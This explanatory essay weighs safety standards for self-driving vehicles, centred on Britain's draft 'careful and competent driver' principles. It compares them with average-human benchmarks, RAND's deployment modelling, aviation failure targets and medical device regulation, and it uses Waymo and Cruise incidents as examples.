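Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles with two aims. Self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and Britain's roads should be safer with them than without. According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026), "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for whether a person is driving safely.

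The government published its draft on 17 June 2026 in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had earlier consulted on three possible standards:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who never causes a crash through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver

Everyone who replied agreed that self-driving vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. The Law Commissions left the choice to ministers. The previous government then proposed a standard of "competent and careful", which 56 per cent of respondents supported and 39 per cent opposed.

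The current government also considered a standard above careful and competent. It rejected the idea because nobody had defined such a standard, and because rules stricter than the UN's could delay the technology and its benefits. The concern about delay is reasonable, but the lack of a definition is a weaker reason, since the department admits that no clear definition of careful and competent driving emerged either.

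The department also decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. Early fleets will be too small to show whether they have met such a target, and crash statistics become available only after ministers have authorised a vehicle. Britain has about one road death per 192 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need 576 million miles without a death to show that its rate was lower, more than twice the distance Waymo has covered without a driver.

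The draft instead lists ten principles that describe behaviour. Several address the kinds of trouble Waymo's cars had on American roads. For example, vehicles should obey temporary restrictions at road works, follow instructions from emergency services and recognise their own limits. British officials have also adapted driving examiners' assessment framework for use with automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority, which is considering how to assess lane-keeping systems, defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

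The department expects vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers to be as safe as those drivers, which is plausible but unproven. A driving test can be short because examiners can assume that a 17-year-old already knows what a flood is and why children run after a ball. Software may not know these things, so it could pass every test and still fail in a situation nobody had thought to include.

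Members of the public in six workshops gave moderate support to the "careful and competent" standard for self-driving vehicles. They accepted it more readily once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's. Many found the phrase ambiguous, and one suggestion was to use the advanced driving test as the benchmark. A separate survey by DG Cities found that a higher standard than "careful and competent" could significantly increase public support for the vehicles.

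The consultation closed on 9 September. The trade body ITS UK supported the draft as a sensible foundation in *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). By early December, the government did not appear to have published its decision.

### How a manufacturer shows compliance

Under the UN rules, a manufacturer shows that it meets the standard mainly through a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. For example, it might claim that its car will stop for a police officer directing traffic, and argue that the car can detect an officer, interpret the signals and remember them if a lorry blocks the view. It would then need evidence for each of these abilities from simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. Gardner (2026) notes in *UN automated driving regulation* that no single kind of test is enough.

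The authorities review the safety case and check whether the manufacturer has considered all reasonably foreseeable situations. They also audit its safety management system, which is how the company finds risks, deals with them and learns from incidents. Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor them, store safety data on board and report serious events. In Britain, ministers must also publish a yearly report on how the self-driving fleet is performing.

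According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told the UN forum that the rules rely more on these processes than on strict pass/fail tests. This lets regulators ask about hazards that no standard test covers, but it also gives the manufacturer a lot of control over the evidence. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a second Department for Transport paper, summarises 80 responses to a call for evidence. Some respondents objected to relying on companies' own safety cases without enough independent scrutiny, and compared this unfavourably with how governments license drivers and regulate medicines.

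Monitoring is essential because even a careful safety case can contain a wrong assumption. Boeing's safety case for the 737 MAX, for example, was wrong about how quickly pilots would diagnose a fault. Several respondents also wanted companies to report near misses. These reports would cover incidents like Waymo cars entering closed freeway lanes, where nobody was injured but a road worker could have been killed.

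### Who and what the average includes

The simplest objection to the average-human benchmark is that it includes people who should not be driving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drunk, exhausted or distracted people drive 5 per cent of all miles and crash ten times as often per mile as attentive drivers. If an attentive driver's crash rate is 1, the average is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45

A car 10 per cent safer than this average would have a rate of about 1.3, so it would crash 30 per cent more often than an attentive driver. To match that driver, it would have to be 31 per cent safer than the average.

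Britain's draft principles avoid this problem by requiring comparisons with unimpaired, undistracted, law-abiding drivers. Manufacturers cannot get a crash rate for such drivers from crash statistics, so they will probably have to use simulated drivers or observed behaviour instead.

Impaired drivers are only one problem with the baseline. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that the average human driver also has an older car and drives on more dangerous roads. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. An automated car that stayed on the safest type could therefore look five times as safe as people without driving any better.

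Koopman, the engineer, and Widen, a law professor, also describe a "risk subsidy". Suppose that people driving an ordinary mix of cars have 100 fatal crashes over some distance, and would have 80 if every car had automatic emergency braking. A company's cars, which have both this braking and a computer driver, have 90 over the same distance. The company can truthfully say its cars have 10 per cent fewer fatal crashes than the ordinary mix of human-driven cars, but they have 12.5 per cent more than they would with people driving them.

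Koopman and Widen cite some evidence that this can happen. In an analysis by Noah Goodall, early users of a driver-assistance feature had an estimated 11 per cent more crashes with the feature on than with it off. That feature needed constant supervision, so the result does not apply directly to robotaxis. The insurance comparison with newer cars suggests that better vehicles explain little of Waymo's advantage.

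### New risks for particular people

A system can also reduce total deaths while killing some people who would otherwise have lived. Koopman and Widen quote Goodall's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives overall, but pedestrians bear a new risk so that other people benefit. They did not choose to ride in the vehicle, and most of them cannot avoid it.

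A 2020 report for the European Commission recommended that automated vehicles not increase the risk to any category of road user. Taken literally, that rule is too strict, because somebody can always define a group small enough to be worse off. Airbags are a useful precedent. In the 1990s, American airbags saved far more people than they killed, but many of those they killed were children. Regulators kept airbags but changed the rules so that manufacturers could make them less forceful, and later required designs safer for children and small adults.

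Britain's draft similarly tells manufacturers to avoid any "disproportionate" increase in risk to a group. That seems workable if regulators collect the right data. Waymo's record shows fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, so there is no sign that it has moved risk onto them. But its published figures have no separate category for road workers.

### Mistakes a competent person would not make

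Koopman and Widen argue that a good average should not excuse negligent driving. If a person runs a red light and kills somebody, courts judge the driver by that incident, even if the driver had gone 40 years without a crash. In their words, a person who saves 1,000 lives does not get "a coupon for one free homicide". They want the same standard for computer drivers, with the manufacturer responsible.

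The American vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, usually recalls vehicles because of a specific dangerous behaviour, whatever their overall crash rate. Waymo therefore had to recall cars that passed stopped school buses and drove into floodwater, even though they had far fewer injury crashes than the average driver.

One objection is that a death matters just as much when an ordinary human mistake causes it. If a regulator grounded a fleet because it made strange mistakes, and its passengers went back to driving themselves, more people might die. But regulators can usually address a fault without grounding the whole fleet. California, for example, barred Waymo's passenger service from freeways while the service continued on city streets. Strange mistakes also deserve attention because they can reveal a gap in what the software can handle, and that gap may cause a worse failure next time.

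Koopman and Widen propose that a computer driver should beat human drivers both on crashes it causes and on all crashes. They do not want regulators to count only the crashes it causes, because a robotaxi that brakes for no visible reason might be hit from behind twice as often as other cars without ever being legally at fault. Their rule is a good one because it also gives companies credit for defensive driving.

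### A bad year for the whole fleet

Two fleets with the same average can also carry very different risks. Suppose that human drivers in some region kill about 100 people a year, mostly in unrelated crashes. Software that replaced them would kill 40 in a normal year. But each year there is also a 1 per cent chance that a faulty update kills 1,000 people before the company can withdraw it. The long-run average is

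40 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 50 deaths a year

On average, the software halves the number of deaths. But there is a 90 per cent chance that ten years will pass without the faulty update, in which case the record will show only 40 deaths a year. A regulator or insurer relying on that record would overestimate the software's safety.

Whether the software is the better choice depends partly on values. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths would choose the software, but others might give extra weight to a disaster that overwhelms hospitals or kills many people in one town. Either way, a regulator has good reason to require companies to release updates in stages and keep the old version ready.

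Koopman and Widen warned in January 2024 that a large power cut could affect hundreds of automated cars at once. The San Francisco power cut in December 2025 did stop many of them, though they blocked streets rather than causing the severe crashes Koopman and Widen feared.

### Blame and public trust

An average does not show who should be held responsible for a particular death. After the 2018 Uber crash, the operator in the test car pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation, while prosecutors did not charge the company. Koopman and Widen see this as an example of what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, in which the nearest person takes the blame for the failings of a whole system. Under Britain's draft, a regulated body will be responsible for making sure its vehicles follow the principles.

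People may also demand more of machines than of each other. Koopman and Widen cite a survey by Liu, Yang and Xu in which a self-driving car had to be four to five times as safe as a human driver to be tolerable, and about a hundred times as safe to be broadly acceptable. Waymo's injury crash rate is between a fifth and a sixth of the benchmark, which would make it roughly tolerable but far from broadly acceptable. Yet many people pay to ride in its cars, so survey answers are a poor guide to what people will use. Pedestrians, however, don't choose to accept the risk as passengers do.

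Trust can disappear quickly. Cruise stopped its driverless service after a single crash in San Francisco, in which its car dragged a pedestrian. If one shocking failure can end a programme, a company that wants to save lives over the long term has a practical reason to aim well above average human competence.

### RAND's case against waiting

The main argument for a lower bar is that delaying deployment leads to more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation modelled how many people would die on US roads if self-driving cars were allowed on sale once they were 10, 75 or 90 per cent safer than the average driver.

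Kalra and Groves ran the model for hundreds of possible futures, varying factors such as how quickly people adopted the cars and how quickly the cars improved. In the short term, the 10 per cent policy saved more lives than waiting did in nearly all of them. In the long term, it did so in all of them, in many cases by more than half a million lives.

A much simpler model with invented inputs shows where such large numbers come from. Suppose 40,000 people a year would die if humans did all the driving. Once regulators allow self-driving cars, these cars take over another 4 per cent of all driving each year. If regulators allow them now, the cars start out 10 per cent safer than people and improve by 5 percentage points a year until they are 90 per cent safer in year 17. If regulators wait, the cars improve just as fast in testing and start in year 17.

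| Policy | Lives saved over 30 years |
|---|---|
| Start now, with cars that keep improving | about 583,000 |
| Wait until the cars are 90 per cent safer | about 151,000 |
| Start now, but the cars never get beyond 10 per cent safer | about 72,000 |
| Start now, but a public backlash stops the cars from year 4 to year 20 | about 81,000 |

Starting now saves about 432,000 more lives than waiting, but more than two-thirds of these are saved from year 17 on, because by then the early start has put many more of the cars on the road. The last two rows show that starting now saves fewer lives than waiting if the cars stop improving, or if early crashes turn the public against them for long enough.

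Regulators would also find the 10 per cent policy hard to apply. A fleet would have to drive about 55 billion miles, some 200 times Waymo's driverless total, to have an 80 per cent chance of confirming a 10 per cent reduction in deaths at a typical US death rate. Injury crashes are much more common, so confirming a 10 per cent reduction in them would take about 160 million miles at Waymo's benchmark rate. But even that is far more than a company can drive before regulators let its cars onto the road.

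Kalra and Groves argued against requiring near-perfection, and a standard based on a careful and competent driver falls far short of that. In the invented example with impaired drivers, a system had to be 31 per cent better than the average driver to match an attentive one, which is much closer to RAND's 10 per cent than to its 90. A regulator can therefore accept most of RAND's argument and still reject average human performance as the standard. Waymo's cars do much better than both standards require on injury crashes in cities, so the dispute about them is mostly over particular behaviours.

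### The person who would otherwise be in charge

A machine's effect on safety also depends on whom it replaces. In the same example, attentive drivers had a crash rate of 1, impaired drivers 10 and the car about 1.3. The car causes more crashes if it replaces only attentive drivers, but if it replaces only impaired drivers, it prevents 87 per cent of their crashes. The number of crashes stays the same if impaired people would have driven about one in 30 of the miles the car takes over.

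A robotaxi outside a bar at closing time might easily exceed that share, but one that mostly replaces sober taxi drivers at midday probably would not. Neither the average driver nor the attentive driver is the right benchmark in both cases, so regulators who want to know the effect on deaths should ask passengers how they would otherwise have travelled.

A fairly low standard can be enough when people are already failing, as it was for Auto GCAS and Garmin's Autoland, but only if the system can detect that the person is failing or does no harm when it gets this wrong. Auto GCAS rarely interferes with a healthy pilot, whereas Autoland can take over from a crew that could have landed safely.

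The same problem arises on a larger scale with medical chatbots. Advice that is only fairly good may help someone alone at night with no access to a clinician, but someone who would otherwise have called an emergency number could die because of it. The chatbot usually lacks the information to distinguish between these users. Its developer should therefore set a high standard for advice to stay at home, and can accept a lower one for general information.

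### Failure targets in aviation

Aviation regulators require any equipment failure that would probably destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which US and European guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. They also do not allow any single failure to cause such a catastrophe, however unlikely it is. Neither requirement depends on how reliable an average pilot is.

Engineers derived the number from the accident record. Airliners at the time had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. That gave a limit of one in ten million hours for all the systems together. The engineers assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion hours.

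The US road death rate is about one death per three million hours of driving, assuming an average speed of 30 mph. The combined limit for aircraft systems is one catastrophe in ten million hours, which is only about three times stricter, although an airliner crash can kill hundreds of people.

Regulators cannot simply apply the target of less than one failure per billion hours to a computer driver. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will break, but a software fault causes a failure every time the right conditions occur. Aviation regulators therefore do not accept a failure probability for software. They instead require more rigorous development and checking as the possible harm increases, and those methods do not yet suit neural networks. Testing cannot show that a computer driver meets the target either, because by the rule of three it would take three billion hours without a failure,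 or 90 billion miles at 30 mph.

Aviation practice is also partly consistent with RAND's argument. US guidance has accepted a failure rate of one in a million for the simplest single-engine aeroplanes, partly because airliner-grade requirements would make useful safety equipment too expensive for their owners. So even the industry with the best-known failure target relaxes it when the alternative is to go without the equipment.

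### Trials and equivalence in medicine

Medical regulators rely more on evidence from patients, but how much they require varies. In the United States, makers of the highest-risk devices generally have to show through clinical studies that the devices are safe and effective. Most other devices that need clearance, including most AI devices, only have to be "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, and that comparison may not involve a physician.

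Judging a new device by its equivalence to an earlier one is quick and usually sensible for small changes, but small losses can add up. If each new device were 2 per cent less accurate than the one before it, the fifth new device would be nearly 10 per cent less accurate than the original. Regulators can prevent this by comparing new devices with a fixed standard from time to time.

The AI system IDx-DR shows how a fixed standard can work. In 2018, it became the first device that US regulators allowed to screen for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the images. Its makers tested it on about 900 patients in primary care clinics, having decided beforehand that it must detect more than 85 per cent of people with the disease and clear more than 82.5 per cent of those without it. It detected 87 per cent and cleared 91 per cent, judged against specialists' readings of more detailed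 images.

Those thresholds allowed some errors, but many people with diabetes miss their regular eye examination, so the alternative was often no screening. The trial also tested the whole device in the kind of clinic that would use it, with the clinics' own staff taking the pictures, so it is better evidence for deployment than a high score on written cases.

General-purpose chatbots have so far mostly avoided both kinds of review. Under US law, whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it for, and OpenAI says ChatGPT's health features are not for diagnosis or treatment. A chatbot that hundreds of millions of people ask about their symptoms therefore did not need the pre-launch trial required of a program that reads eye photographs in a clinic.
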